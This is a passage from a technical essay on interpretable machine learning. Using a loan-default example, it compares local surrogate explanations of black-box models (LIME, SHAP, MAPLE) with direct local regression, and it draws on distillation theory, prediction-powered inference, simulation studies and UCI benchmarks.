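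In *SGD-Based Knowledge Distillation with Bayesian Teachers*, Morad, Shlezinger and Eldar (2026) study how the benefit depends on the quality of the teacher's probabilities. A student trained on exact probabilities converges with less noise than one trained on recorded labels. This advantage shrinks as the probabilities get noisier and eventually disappears. Bayesian teachers usually estimate probabilities better, and in their experiments, students of Bayesian teachers were up to 4.27% more accurate than students of ordinary teachers.

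Lower variance during training does not always lead to a better final model. In *Two Mathematical Models of Knowledge Distillation*, Xie, Schmidt and Duchi (2026) consider a teacher that is a linear or logistic regression on all the features, and a student of the same kind that uses only some of them. They prove that the student converges to the same coefficients whether it trains on the outcomes or on the teacher's predictions. Distillation only speeds up convergence, and the gain in efficiency grows with the noise in the labels.

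Linear regression shows why. Least squares projects the outcomes onto the space that the features span, and projecting onto all the features and then onto a few of them gives the same result as projecting onto the few directly. Speed matters little for a local surrogate, since a computer solves a small least-squares problem exactly. A surrogate that used the same rows and weights as a linear black box would therefore gain nothing. This result doesn't apply to the straight-line example above, because the black box weighted all 6,000 loans equally, while the surrogate was fitted only to a narrow window.

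### A break-even condition

Whether the surrogate comes closer to m depends on how large the black box's error is relative to the noise. The condition below is an original derivation, not a published theorem. It assumes that both methods use the same neighbourhood with equal weights, and it compares each method's slope with the slope from the same fit on m.

- The surrogate's slope is off by at most δ/h, the limit derived earlier, with h again the standard deviation of the points along the feature.
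- The direct slope is right on average, and noise gives it a standard error of σ/(√n_eff · h).

The surrogate is sure to have the smaller typical (root mean square) error if its limit is below the direct slope's standard error. Both sides contain 1/h, which cancels:

δ < σ/√n_eff

The right-hand side is also the standard error of the fitted value in the direct regression. The surrogate therefore does better than the direct regression if the black box estimates the average outcome near the case more accurately than an average of the neighbours' outcomes would. Correlated features do not change this condition, because they shrink the usable spread of the feature by the same factor in both formulas.

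| Effective number of observations near the case | Threshold for δ if σ = 1 | Threshold for δ in the loan example (σ = 0.38) |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.2 | 7.6 percentage points |
| 100 | 0.1 | 3.8 percentage points |
| 2,500 | 0.02 | 0.76 percentage points |

With 25 neighbours, a fairly crude model is good enough, but with 2,500, the model must be ten times as accurate. The number of features matters mainly because it affects the number of neighbours.

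By the same condition, a black box with local excess error δ gives a better slope than direct regression on fewer than σ²/δ² neighbours. For the loan model that misses the true risk by two percentage points, this threshold is about 360 neighbours, provided the model is equally accurate near the case.

This condition is sufficient but not necessary, because it assumes that the black box's error has the most harmful shape, a straight trend across the neighbourhood. Let s be the standard deviation of that error within the neighbourhood and ρ its correlation with the feature. If the features are uncorrelated with each other, the surrogate's slope is off by exactly |ρ|s/h, and the surrogate is more accurate if and only if |ρ|s < σ/√n_eff. With a correlation of 0.3, 25 neighbours and σ = 1, the surrogate is more accurate for any s below 0.67.

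The derivation also ignores the misfit from curvature in m, which both methods share. If the analyst wants the derivative of m exactly at the case, the black box's error may add to that misfit or partly cancel it, so the condition is a good guide only where the misfit is small.

Checking the condition near one case is difficult. Suppose the black box is perfect and the direct regression uses 25 neighbours. Showing that the black box predicts better, by twice the standard error of the difference, requires about 400 held-out neighbours, 16 times as many as the regression uses. An analyst who had those 400 outcomes could add them to the direct regression instead, which would lower the threshold from 0.2 to about 0.05. Comparing the two methods' predictions over the whole portfolio is much easier, but the result may not hold for this applicant.

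### Memorised noise and permanent bias

If a black box reproduces its training outcomes exactly, a surrogate fitted at the training rows is identical to a direct regression and so has no advantage over it. The black box's error at these rows is the noise in the outcomes, so δ is about σ. The sufficient condition therefore fails whenever there is more than one neighbour, even though the surrogate is exactly as accurate as the direct regression.

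Querying the model between training rows may not help either. For example, a nearest-neighbour model assigns each new applicant the outcome of the most similar past borrower. Fitting a surrogate to a million synthetic queries around a case then amounts to a regression on the recorded outcomes, with each outcome weighted by the share of the window closest to that borrower. The large number of queries nearly eliminates the surrogate's sampling error, but its slope still contains the noise in the borrowers' outcomes.

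More queries don't correct bias in the black box. Suppose a heavy penalty during training halves every slope that the black box learns, so it has a slope of 0.2 where the true slope is 0.4. A surrogate then returns 0.2, an error of 0.2. Direct regression in the window of 0.05 on either side of the case has a standard error below 0.2 once there are more than about 4,300 loans. Beyond that number, direct regression is more accurate, and its advantage keeps growing with more loans unless the developer retrains the black box with a lighter penalty.

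### Using the teacher to predict errors

Yamamoto and Wainwright study this kind of bias and propose a way to remove it. Their teacher learns from n labelled "source" records, while the student must predict well at "target" points that have no outcomes. For a lender, the source records could be past loans and the target points new applicants. The usual approach, which they call student soft matching, fits the student to the teacher's predictions at the target points. Their alternative, residual-as-teacher, fits the teacher to the student's mistakes:

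1. The analyst computes the student's errors on the labelled source records.
2. A fresh copy of the teacher learns to predict those errors from the features.
3. The analyst subtracts the predicted errors from the student's values at the target points and refits the student to the result.
4. The cycle repeats until the student stops changing.

If the true slope is 0.4 and the teacher halves every slope it estimates, soft matching gives the student a slope of 0.2. Under residual-as-teacher, a student that starts with a slope of zero is off by 0.4. The teacher's estimate captures half of that error, which moves the student to 0.2. Each further round halves the remaining error, so the student moves to 0.3, then 0.35, and so on towards 0.4. The teacher is just as biased in every round, but its bias applies to a smaller error each time. If the student's form cannot represent the true function,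 some bias remains. The procedure can also bring back noise that the teacher had smoothed away, so the student needs a suitable penalty of its own.

Their separation theorem concerns kernel ridge regression, which fits a flexible function while penalising its size. The teacher has a fixed penalty λ, and the student's penalty γ is free to vary. Two exponents describe how quickly the finer patterns in the features fade: α for the source records and β for the target points. R limits the size of the true function. Once n is large enough, there are problems in which the worst-case mean squared errors over the target points are as follows:

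- Soft matching has an error of at least c·R² for some positive constant c, whatever the student's penalty and however many records there are.
- Residual-as-teacher, with a suitable γ, has an error of at most a constant times R²(σ²/(nR²))^(2β/(2α+1)).

When there are as many target points as source records, no method that uses the same data can improve on the second rate by more than a constant factor. With α = β = 1, the error shrinks as n^(−2/3), so 1,000 times as much data makes it 100 times smaller.

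The constant c depends on the teacher's penalty, λ. When the source and target distributions match and λ is small, the formula in the proof makes c roughly λ/4, so the persistent error is about 2.5% of R² at λ = 0.1 and 0.25% at λ = 0.01. Developers normally reduce the penalty as their data grow, which would make this error shrink too. The theorem shows a risk with teachers whose bias nobody reduces. It does not show that fitting a model's outputs always fails in large samples.

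The persistent error comes from the teacher's penalty and remains even when the source and target distributions are identical, although Yamamoto and Wainwright call the relevant term "shift bias". Covariate shift, a difference between the two distributions, does change how fast residual-as-teacher learns. With α = 2 and β = 1, its error shrinks as n^(−0.4), compared with n^(−0.67) for a student trained on the same number of labelled target points. Yamamoto and Wainwright call this malign shift. In the benign case, where α is smaller than β, labelled source records are more useful than labelled target points would be. With α = 1 and β = 1.4, the error shrinks as n^(−0.93) for residual-as-teacher and n^(−0.74) for the student trained on target points.

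Simulations matched the theory. One set used Laplace kernels, target points spread uniformly between 0 and 1, and three source distributions, one of them identical to the target distribution. In all three cases, as the source data grew, the error of soft matching levelled off while the error of residual-as-teacher kept falling. The same pattern appeared with small neural networks, which the theorem does not cover.

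Their test on real data used ImageNette, which has 13,394 photographs in ten easily distinguished classes. They reduced each image to 40 numbers computed by a pretrained network, and created covariate shift by corrupting the target images at five levels of severity. The teachers were small neural networks with either 4 or 16 units in their first layer, and the narrower one had the stronger bias. The student was a simple ten-class classifier. Over 100 random splits of the data, soft matching had a slightly lower prediction loss at low corruption, and residual-as-teacher did better as corruption increased. Residual-as-teacher's advantage appeared with both teachers under pixelation, and was much greater with the more biased teacher under elastic blur.

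The soft-matching result at low corruption shows that correcting a bias can add more error than it removes. All these comparisons measure predictions averaged over many target points, so they do not directly test the slope at one case. Residual-as-teacher also needs labelled records and repeated retraining of the teacher's type of model. The lender could do this, but an applicant who can only query the finished black box could not.

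### Correcting the surrogate with observed outcomes

A simpler correction needs no retraining if the analyst has outcomes that the black box did not train on. The analyst fits the surrogate to the black box's outputs at many points, then fits a second local regression to the black box's residuals y − f(x) on the labelled records, and adds the slopes:

combined slope = slope of f at many points + slope of (y − f) at labelled records

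Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023) develop this estimator for ordinary linear regression in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, and similar ones for averages, quantiles and logistic regression. On average, the residual slope equals the slope of m minus the slope of f, apart from small-sample effects. Adding it to the slope of f therefore gives the slope of m on average, however bad the black box is. In the earlier example, the black box has a slope of −0.2 and the true slope is 0.4, so the residual slope averages 0.6 and the sum averages 0.4.

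The two regressions must describe the same neighbourhood. If the surrogate uses LIME's invented applicants and the residuals come from real borrowers, a curved f can have a different slope in each set of points, and the errors do not cancel. The basic method therefore uses real cases without outcomes, such as recent applicants, drawn from the same population as the labelled records.

If both regressions use the same points and weights, the residual slope equals the direct slope minus the surrogate slope, as shown earlier. Adding the surrogate slope back gives the direct slope, so the black box has no effect on the estimate. Any gain must come from additional points without observed outcomes.

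That gain is limited, because the residuals contain all the noise in the outcomes. For the average default rate in the loan portfolio, a perfect black box and unlimited unlabelled applicants would reduce the variance of the estimate only from 0.141/n to 0.131/n, or by 7%. The gain is usually smaller still for a local slope, because the direct regression already fits the trend in m and the black box can only help with the remaining curvature. If m is straight within the neighbourhood, even a perfect black box does not make the combined slope more precise. A surrogate on its own can avoid the noise, but it relies on the black box being accurate near the case.

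The method saves more labelled examples when the features determine most of the outcome. Angelopoulos and colleagues compared it with classical estimates on six scientific problems and found that it needed 15% to 60% fewer labelled examples to reach the same conclusion. To detect that chemical modifications of proteins are more common in their disordered regions, for example, the combined method needed 316 labels and the classical method needed 799. The predictions came from the protein-structure system AlphaFold, and treating them as real measurements substantially overestimated the association and gave a confidence interval far too narrow to include the true value. Intervals based on predictions alone also missed the true value in the other problems.

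Sui, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Conditional Inference*, adapt the method to the average outcome at a single point x₀. They learn a weight w(x) for each case from the features alone. Up to a common factor, the two variances with n labelled and N unlabelled cases are:

| Method | Variance |
|---|---|
| Labelled outcomes only | Var(w·(y − θ))/n |
| Combined | Var(w·(y − f))/n + Var(w·(f − θ))/N |

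Here θ is the average outcome at x₀. If N is much larger than n, the combined method is more precise whenever subtracting the black box's predictions from the outcomes leaves less weighted variation than subtracting θ does. A very inaccurate black box can make the interval wider, but it remains valid in large samples. In simulations and in applications to census incomes and blog popularity, Sui and colleagues obtained much narrower intervals than with labelled data alone, without losing coverage. Their theory covers one number at a time, so it does not yet provide intervals for a vector of local slopes. *Local Prediction-Powered Inference* (2024) applies the correction to locally weighted polynomial regression, which includes local linear fits.

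### Why the residuals must come from unseen records

The correction fails if it uses outcomes the black box was trained on. For example, a model might return the recorded outcome for every borrower in its training data and 0.23 − 0.2x for everyone else. A surrogate fitted to its outputs for new applicants would have a slope of −0.2. Every residual on the training records would be zero, so the correction would leave the slope at −0.2, with a misleadingly small standard error. On 4,800 held-out loans with debt ratios between 0.06 and 0.54, the residual slope would be about 0.6, with a standard error of 0.04. Adding this slope would bring the estimate close to the true value of 0.4. Most black boxes fit only part of the noise in their training data, but their training residuals still understate the error on new cases.

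Holding records back leaves fewer for training, but cross-fitting avoids most of this loss. The analyst splits the records into, say, five parts and trains five models, each on four of them. For each model, the analyst computes residuals on the part it did not train on and adds their slope to the slope of the model's outputs on the unlabelled cases. The final estimate is the average of the five sums. Every record contributes to both training and correction, but never to both for the same model. The result estimates the slope of m and no longer describes the particular model that refused the applicant.

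*Knowledge Distillation as Semiparametric Inference* (2021) applies the same two tools to distillation, with a correction term for teachers that underfit and cross-fitting as a separate safeguard. It warns that the correction often adds far too much variance for standard distillation losses, because it divides by the teacher's predicted probabilities. For example, if a student learns the logarithm of the default risk, the correction divides each residual by the predicted risk, so a default at a predicted risk of 1% counts as an error of 99. A surrogate fitted to the probabilities themselves avoids this division, so the same default counts as an error of 0.99.

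## Simulations in which the true relationship is known

An analyst cannot check a local slope against the truth for real borrowers because their regression function is unobservable. In a simulation, the researcher writes the formula for m, generates outcomes from it, trains a black box on them and compares the explanation with the true slope. The limits derived so far describe how large the errors can be, while a simulation measures their actual size, but only for the kinds of data the researcher generates.

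*From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation*, by Tong Wang, Ronilo Ragodos, Lu Feng and Jeffrey Hu, applies this test to LIME and to SHAP, a popular method for computing Shapley values. The researchers undertook the study out of concern about business research. They reviewed 181 papers and found that 42.5% treated explanations of a model as facts about the data. In the leading journals, the share was 16.1%.

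### Explanations of 81 invented datasets

Wang and colleagues varied four factors at three levels each and generated a dataset of 5,000 rows for each of the 81 combinations. For each dataset, they trained models from several families and explained the best one. They scored the explanations on direction alignment, which is how often an explanation has the same sign as the true effect, and strength alignment, which is how well it reproduces the relative importance of the features.

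Both scores were high on average, but their distributions had long left tails. In the worst cases, LIME's direction alignment fell to about 0.5, no better than chance. The tail matters more than the average to an analyst with a single dataset. If nine datasets in ten scored 0.95 and the tenth scored 0.5, the average would still be above 0.9, and an analyst with the tenth could not tell from the explanation alone.

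Getting the sign right is also a fairly easy test. Suppose the true slopes vary around zero from case to case with standard deviation τ, and the errors in the estimated slopes vary independently with standard deviation ε. If both are normally distributed, the expected share of correct signs is 1 − arctan(ε/τ)/π:

| Size of the slope errors (ε/τ) | Expected share of correct signs |
|---|---|
| 0.25 | 92% |
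| 0.5 | 85% |
| 1 | 75% |
| 3 | 60% |
| 10 | 53% |

When the errors are as large as the slopes themselves, three in four estimated slopes still have the correct sign. The direction score can therefore be high even when the slopes are useless for estimating how much a borrower's risk would differ at a lower debt ratio. Random error brings the score close to 0.5 only when it is many times larger than the true slopes, so a score that low suggests a systematic fault.

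When risk rises steadily with a feature, LIME's default bins give about half of the cases a coefficient with the wrong sign, even if the black box is perfect. The high averages rule this out as a general explanation of the results, but anyone who repeats the test needs to switch off the bins, which are on by default.

The strength score has a different weakness. For LIME, Wang and colleagues compare the explanation of the black box with the explanation LIME gives for the true function. This isolates the error due to the black box, because any distortion from LIME itself affects both explanations and cancels out. A black box that matched the true function exactly would therefore get a perfect score even where LIME exaggerates the importance of one feature, as it did in Garreau and von Luxburg's linear example.

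The results for SHAP do not carry over to LIME, because a SHAP value is not a slope. *Explainable AI in Spatial Analysis* (2025) warns against reading a SHAP value as a regression coefficient, since it measures how much a feature contributed to one prediction. For a linear model with independent features, the SHAP value is the slope times the feature's value minus its average. If predicted risk rises by 0.4 per unit of the debt ratio and the average ratio is 0.4, an applicant with a ratio of 0.3 gets a SHAP value of −0.04. The value is negative even though the slope is positive, because the applicant's ratio is below average. An applicant with an average ratio gets a SHAP value of zero, whatever the slope.

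Wang and colleagues also compared models in four bands of accuracy and found that more accurate models tended to have better-aligned explanations. This agrees with the limit δ/h, although a good test score does not guarantee that a model is accurate near a particular case.

### What a simulation can say about bandwidth

Whether a narrow or a wide window performs better in a simulation depends on the true relationship being simulated. *LIME and Neighborhood*, a textbook chapter, varies the kernel width on globally linear relationships and on relationships whose coefficients differ from place to place. When the features are not binned and the black box is linear, every width gives the same correct slope, so a narrow window cannot perform better in such a simulation.

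The kernel width matters when the slope changes. Suppose a black box's predicted risk rises by 0.4 per unit of debt ratio up to a ratio of 0.3, then stays flat. For an applicant at 0.2, an evenly weighted window extending 0.1 to each side gives the correct slope of 0.4, while one extending 0.2 to each side gives 0.34. If the researcher had placed the bend at 0.25, the narrower window would also have given the wrong slope. A kernel width that did well on simulated data is a good choice for real data only if the real function bends about as often.

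### Ten accurate models, one dataset

Many models can fit the same data about equally well, which Leo Breiman called the Rashomon effect. Wang and colleagues compared the explanations of ten models whose accuracies differed by no more than 3%, and found that one feature ranked first in importance under one model and eleventh under another.

When explanations of two models rank the variables differently, at least one ranking is wrong about the borrowers. This matters to a regulator, but an applicant only needs an explanation of the model that refused the loan.

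The disagreement can still serve as a warning. Wang and colleagues found that agreement between the explanations of similarly accurate models correlated with strength alignment at 0.695 for LIME and 0.792 for SHAP, so agreement accounts for roughly half of the variation in LIME's strength alignment and 63% of SHAP's. An analyst can compute the agreement without knowing m, so it is one of the few diagnostics from a simulation that also work on real data.

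But the diagnostic, like the strength score, can miss distortion caused by LIME's bins. If the bins distort the explanations of all ten models in the same way, those explanations will agree with one another and with LIME's explanation of the true function. High agreement then shows that the choice of model made little difference, but the coefficients could still be poor estimates of the slopes.

Wang and colleagues tested whether it helps to average the explanations of models that disagree, but their main text and appendix conflict on what averaging does, so it is unclear from the study whether it helps. The benefit could depend on how much of their error the models share. Suppose each model's slope is off by a shared error of 0.1 plus an error of its own with a standard deviation of 0.2. The typical error of one model is then 0.22. Averaging ten models reduces it to 0.12, but averaging even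 a thousand cannot reduce it below 0.1. The shared error comes from anything the models have in common, such as the noise in their training data or a penalty that flattens every slope.

### Five models of a simulated credit score

A smaller simulation contains both kinds of error. Li (2026), in *All Explanations are Wrong, But Many Are Useful*, adapted an example from the earlier version of Wang and colleagues' study and generated 10,000 credit scores from this formula:

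score = 850 + 2.5 · history − 15 · inquiries − 4 · delinquencies − 100 · utilization

The features are independent and uniformly distributed. History ranges from 0 to 50, inquiries from 0 to 10, delinquencies from 0 to 24, and utilization (the share of available credit in use) from 0 to 1. Li trained five black-box models, all with low error, and computed SHAP importances for each.

The true importances follow from the slopes. An evenly distributed feature is on average a quarter of its range away from its mean, so history, with a slope of 2.5 and a range of 50, has an importance of 2.5 · 50/4 = 31.25 points. The last column below shows the average over the five models.

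| Feature | Truth | Random forest | Support vector machine | Multilayer perceptron | Convolutional network | Recurrent network | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| History | 31.25 | 29.6 | 27.7 | 30.5 | 35.4 | 31.4 | 30.9 |
| Inquiries | 37.5 | 35.8 | 35.6 | 36.5 | 37.8 | 41.8 | 37.5 |
| Delinquencies | 24 | 22.4 | 22.9 | 23.4 | 25.4 | 22.1 | 23.2 |
| Utilization | 25 | 24 | 22.7 | 23.8 | 22.6 | 23.7 | 23.4 |

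The five explanations differ modestly, although Li emphasises that they differ and that even the order of importance can change. The typical error is about 6% and the largest is 13%. All five models rank inquiries first and history second. Only delinquencies and utilization change order, and their true importances differ by a single point.

Averaging the five models cuts the typical error from about 6% to 3%. It removes the error in the importance of inquiries entirely, because the recurrent network's overestimate happens to offset the underestimates of three other models. But all five models underestimate the importance of utilization, so their average is still almost 7% too low. A user who saw only these five estimates, which lie between 22.6 and 24, would probably conclude, wrongly, that the true value was in that range.

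Li concludes that finite data cannot determine which explanation reflects the truth. That is a fair warning about complicated relationships, but this dataset illustrates it poorly. The formula has no noise term, so ordinary linear regression on any five borrowers whose features are not degenerate recovers all four slopes exactly. Direct local regression does the same at any bandwidth that leaves enough borrowers in the window. The linear model would also predict every other score without error, which none of the five black boxes appears to do.

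If random influences moved each score by 20 points, a linear regression on all 10,000 rows would still estimate the slope for history with a standard error of 0.014. A direct regression within a window covering a fifth of each feature's range would use only about 16 borrowers, and its standard error would be at least 1.7, compared with a true slope of 2.5. The convolutional network's importance for history is 13% too high, which corresponds to a slope error of about 0.33 if the network is close to linear. A surrogate of this network would then be much more accurate than the narrow direct regression, but less accurate than the linear regression on all the data.

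This ordering depends on the formula being linear, because the global regression then assumes the correct shape for m, and the black boxes come close to learning it.

Li then proposes collecting many explanations with similar fidelity and aggregating them, an approach called Rashomon explanation. Li uses "fidelity" to mean agreement with the true relationships in the data, while most of the LIME literature uses it to mean agreement with the black box. A theorem partly motivates the proposal. Suppose an explanation, used as a prediction rule, has an average loss within 0.01 of the true model's, but its loss in one region is 0.5 higher than the true model's. If the population changes so that an extra tenth of it comes from that region, the explanation's loss exceeds the true model's by at least 0.04. The same applies to a direct local regression, which can be badly wrong about borrowers outside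 its window.

The software that implements the idea uses three language-model agents, one to write explanations in ordinary language, one to make predictions from them, and one to revise the instructions until the prediction error stabilizes. Li tested it on data about customer churn, clinical survival and clicks on a live-streaming platform, where it predicted better than existing models. The better predictions are evidence that the explanations contain useful information, but the tests cannot establish that they describe the true relationships in the data correctly, because nobody knows what those relationships are.

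### Correlated features

Many features in a credit file are correlated, unlike those in Li's simulation. Correlation makes both local surrogates and direct regression less reliable, but the analyst normally sees a warning sign only with direct regression.

Suppose again that the file contains both the applicant's and the credit bureau's version of the debt ratio, but that the two no longer always match and risk truly depends on the first with a slope of 0.4. A direct regression uses 1,000 neighbours, whose debt ratios have a standard deviation of 0.1 in both versions, and the noise is again 0.38. The width of its 95% confidence intervals depends on the correlation between the two versions:

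| Correlation | Interval for each slope | Interval for the sum of the slopes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | ± 0.24 | ± 0.33 |
| 0.9 | ± 0.54 | ± 0.24 |
| 0.99 | ± 1.7 | ± 0.24 |
| 0.999 | ± 5.3 | ± 0.24 |

As the correlation rises, the data contain less information about how to divide the effect between the two features, so the interval for each slope widens. The sum of the slopes, which describes how risk changes when both versions rise together, becomes slightly easier to estimate. An analyst who sees very wide intervals for both slopes therefore knows to report their sum.

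When features are nearly identical, a black box's training method determines how it divides the effect between them. A ridge penalty gives each a slope of about 0.2, while the Lasso may put the whole effect on one of them. A decision tree splits on whichever feature separates the outcomes slightly better in its sample. A surrogate then estimates a number for each feature with hardly any sampling error, although the data did not determine how the effect should be divided.

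The warning comes from ordinary least squares and its standard errors, so direct regression can lack it too. A local fit with a ridge penalty, as in local linear forests, can also return two stable slopes of 0.2. If one feature is an exact copy of the other, unpenalised least squares has no unique solution, and software usually drops one of the features or reports an error.

A surrogate can also have an interval. Ghidini (2024), in *Statistics and explainability*, complains that explanation methods usually return a single result with no measure of its uncertainty, and recommends the bootstrap, in which the analyst resamples the data many times, recomputes the explanation each time and reports the spread. Ghidini assigns uncertainty about the model to the training stage, before the explanation. This suits the applicant, whose question is about one fixed model. For the regulator, the analyst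 has to retrain the black box on every resample, because otherwise the interval omits the arbitrary division.

Retraining still may not reveal the problem. A tree-based model might rely mostly on the applicant's debt ratio in one resample and the bureau's in the next, which would produce a suitably wide interval. But a ridge regression would split the effect equally between them every time, so its bootstrap intervals for both features would be narrow around 0.2 and would exclude the true slopes of 0.4 and 0.

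Wang and colleagues simulated correlation between only one pair of features. At the highest correlation, one feature was an exact copy of the other. Each still has a definite effect in the formula that generated the outcomes, but no method could recover the two effects from the data, so a poor score there doesn't indicate a flaw in the explainer. A credit file is more likely to contain dozens of moderately correlated features, and results for a single pair are a weak guide to how the errors would add up.

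### Would direct regression have done better?

Wang and colleagues did not run a direct local regression on their 81 datasets, so their results show how often explanations of a black box misdescribe the data, but not whether an analyst would have learned more without the black box. The local linear forest simulations described earlier scored predictions from models fitted directly to outcomes, but they included no surrogate.

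The number of features varied little in Wang and colleagues' datasets, so their results also provide little evidence about the problem that most affects direct regression, which is that neighbourhoods must widen as features are added. A calculation gives some idea of the effect. With 5,000 rows and eleven independent, evenly spread features, a window that holds 500 rows has to include the nearest 81% of the data along every axis.

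A window this wide can still get the direction right. Suppose the outcome depends on one of the eleven features through the U-shaped curve 4(x − 0.5)², for x between 0 and 1, with noise of 1. At x = 0.75 the true slope is 2. The nearest 81% of the data run from 0.19 to 1, and the best straight line over that range has a slope of 0.76, with a standard error of about 0.19 from noise. The estimate will almost certainly have the right sign, but 0.76 is less than half the true slope. A surrogate with h = 0.1 is guaranteed to be closer to the true slope if the black box's local excess error is below about 0.12.

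Direct regression on these data would therefore probably have scored better on the direction of its slopes than on their size. It would have done well on both if the formula were nearly linear, because a wide window then adds little bias.

### Evidence from maps

Geographers have used simulated data to compare explanations of black-box models with direct local regressions. Their standard local regression method, geographically weighted regression, fits a separate linear regression at every location and gives nearby observations more weight. A multiscale version lets each feature have its own bandwidth. Both are direct local regressions because they are fitted to observed outcomes, but they measure nearness only by position on the map.

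Choosing neighbours by location avoids most of the shortage of neighbours. If 5,000 places are spread evenly over a square, a window covering a fifth of each side contains 200 of them, whether the regression has three features or eleven. But the method assumes that the relationship within each window is linear in the features, however much those features vary. It can describe risk that rises with debt more steeply in one city than in another, but without extra terms it cannot describe risk that first falls and then rises with debt in the same city.

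In 2022 the geographer Ziqi Li used simulated spatial data to compare SHAP explanations of boosted decision trees with local regression models. According to *Explainable AI in Spatial Analysis*, the explanations recovered spatially varying effects similar to the coefficients from multiscale geographically weighted regression. The trees' features included the coordinates, so the model could learn effects that varied by place. The agreement is encouraging for surrogates, but the comparison used SHAP, whose values first had to be converted into coefficients.

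*GeoShapley* (2023) builds that conversion into the explanation method. It treats location as a single joint feature and separates location's own effect from its interactions with the other features. It uses the rate at which an interaction changes with a feature as that feature's local coefficient. On simulated data, the study applied the same procedure to seven methods, including linear regression, a support vector machine and multiscale geographically weighted regression, so the maps were comparable across models. Ordinary linear regression necessarily produced the same slopes everywhere.

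*Can Moran Eigenvectors Improve Machine Learning of Spatial Data?* (2025) tests whether explanations of machine-learning models recover known effects, some of which are curved. The study assigned these effects to US counties and trained several models with the coordinates as inputs. The explanations reproduced the main regional pattern, with strong positive effects in states such as Arizona and Montana and strong negative ones in Texas and Florida. They also recovered a U-shaped effect and a linear one.

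The random forest was less accurate than the other models, and its explanations showed weaker regional differences, especially when the true effects varied sharply from place to place. Any surrogate of an over-smoothed black box will understate differences in this way. A regression with spatially varying coefficients, fitted directly to the outcomes, missed the U-shape because its formula had no curved terms, and data from more counties would not have fixed this. A regression that was also local in the feature could have followed the curve, but it would have had fewer neighbours at each location.

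## Benchmarks on real data that fit outputs and outcomes alike

Real datasets contain the noise, correlated features and irregular relationships that simulations often leave out. They do not supply true slopes to compare against, so researchers who benchmark local methods on them can measure how well a fit predicts held-out outcomes or how well it reproduces a black box's outputs. Most report only one of the two, but the creators of MAPLE, a 2018 method, reported both.

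### One method for both kinds of response

Plumb, Molitor and Talwalkar (2018) built MAPLE from two earlier methods, SILO and DStump, in *Model Agnostic Supervised Local Explanations*. Bloniarz, Talwalkar and colleagues (2016) proposed SILO in *Supervised Neighborhoods for Distributed Nonparametric Regression* because local models that rely on ordinary distances can perform poorly when there are many features. SILO fits a linear regression with the random-forest weights described earlier. DStump ranks features by how much they reduce the spread of the outcomes when a tree splits on them at its root. MAPLE uses SILO's weights but keeps only the highest-ranked features in the regression, and a validation set determines how many.

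MAPLE is a direct local regression when fitted to observed outcomes, and a local surrogate at observed points when fitted to a black box's predictions for the same rows.

Plumb and colleagues used eight datasets from the public repository of the University of California, Irvine (UCI). They trained on half of each dataset, used a quarter for validation and tested on the rest. They also standardised every variable, including the outcome, so a model that always predicts the average has a root mean squared error of about 1. These are the errors on held-out outcomes, averaged over 50 random splits:

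| Dataset | Rows | Features | Linear model | Random forest | Boosted trees | SILO | MAPLE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autompgs | 392 | 8 | 0.446 | 0.416 | 0.392 | 0.378 | 0.381 |
| Communities | 1,993 | 103 | 0.781 | 0.745 | 0.709 | 0.724 | 0.688 |
| Crimes | 2,214 | 103 | 0.327 | 1.012 | 0.968 | 0.531 | 0.331 |
| Day | 731 | 15 | 0.000 | 0.204 | 0.104 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Happiness | 578 | 8 | 0.001 | 0.644 | 0.344 | 0.001 | 0.001 |
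| Housing | 506 | 12 | 0.560 | 0.486 | 0.395 | 0.409 | 0.419 |
| Music | 1,059 | 70 | 0.935 | 0.742 | 0.658 | 0.881 | 0.764 |
| Red wine | 1,599 | 12 | 0.814 | 0.780 | 0.783 | 0.779 | 0.778 |

Here, SILO and MAPLE take their weights from the random forest. Boosted trees are a black-box model that sums many small trees, each correcting the errors of the previous ones.

On the Music dataset, direct regression has too little data. SILO estimates 71 coefficients for each case from about 530 training rows, and its error is 0.881. MAPLE keeps fewer than six features on average, which reduces the error to 0.764, but the forest (0.742) and the boosted trees (0.658) still predict better. The boosted trees' excess squared error is lower than MAPLE's by about 15% of the outcome's variance, so a surrogate of the boosted trees would start from a noticeably better approximation of m.

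The number of features alone doesn't determine which method has the lowest error. Communities has more features than Music and about twice as many rows, yet MAPLE has the lowest error on Communities, where it uses about 54 of the 103 features.

On Crimes, the forest predicts slightly worse than a constant, while a plain linear model has a root-mean-square error of 0.327. MAPLE with weights from boosted trees has an error of 0.295. That error includes the noise, so the noise variance is at most about 0.09 (0.295 squared). The forest's squared error is about 1.02, so at least 0.93 of it is not noise. Its predictions therefore miss the true average outcome by a root mean square of about 0.97 or more, and a faithful surrogate would describe a model that had learned almost nothing useful.

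The linear model predicts Day and Happiness almost perfectly, so these outcomes contain practically no noise and m is a known straight-line function. The break-even condition derived earlier implies that direct regression does well without noise, however few neighbours it has. Its success on these two datasets is therefore weak evidence that it would do well on noisy outcomes such as loan defaults.

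### Testing an explanation at perturbed points

The usual fidelity test compares an explanation with the black box only at the case being explained. A flat line at the height of the prediction passes this test perfectly, although it gives every feature a slope of zero. Plumb and colleagues instead perturb each test case five times, adding random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to every feature, and compare the explanation's value with the black box's output at each perturbed point. They call this metric "causal" because it measures the effect of changing the model's inputs, but it doesn't measure causal effects on real outcomes.

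The comparison of MAPLE and LIME used a support vector regression (SVR), a flexible model that predicts from similarity to training rows. Over 25 trials, MAPLE had a lower error than LIME on seven of the eight datasets. On Housing, for example, MAPLE's error was 0.206 and LIME's was 0.366. The exception was Crimes, where LIME's error was 0.183 and MAPLE's was 0.232, but that difference was not statistically significant.

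The SVR's error on the outcomes in Crimes was 0.895. With the same limit on the noise, its predictions must differ from the true average outcome by at least about 0.84. So LIME, with an error of 0.183, described a very inaccurate model fairly closely.

These results don't include MAPLE's error on real outcomes when it is fitted to the SVR's predictions. That would be the most useful number for comparing the two approaches, but we can calculate bounds on it. If the SVR's error is 0.895 and MAPLE is within 0.232 of the SVR, MAPLE's error must be at least 0.66, twice its error of 0.331 when fitted directly to the outcomes. This is approximate because Plumb and colleagues measured fidelity at perturbed points and accuracy at real ones. The same calculation favours the direct fit on Day and Happiness. On the other five datasets, the range of possible errors is too wide to tell which fit predicts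 better.

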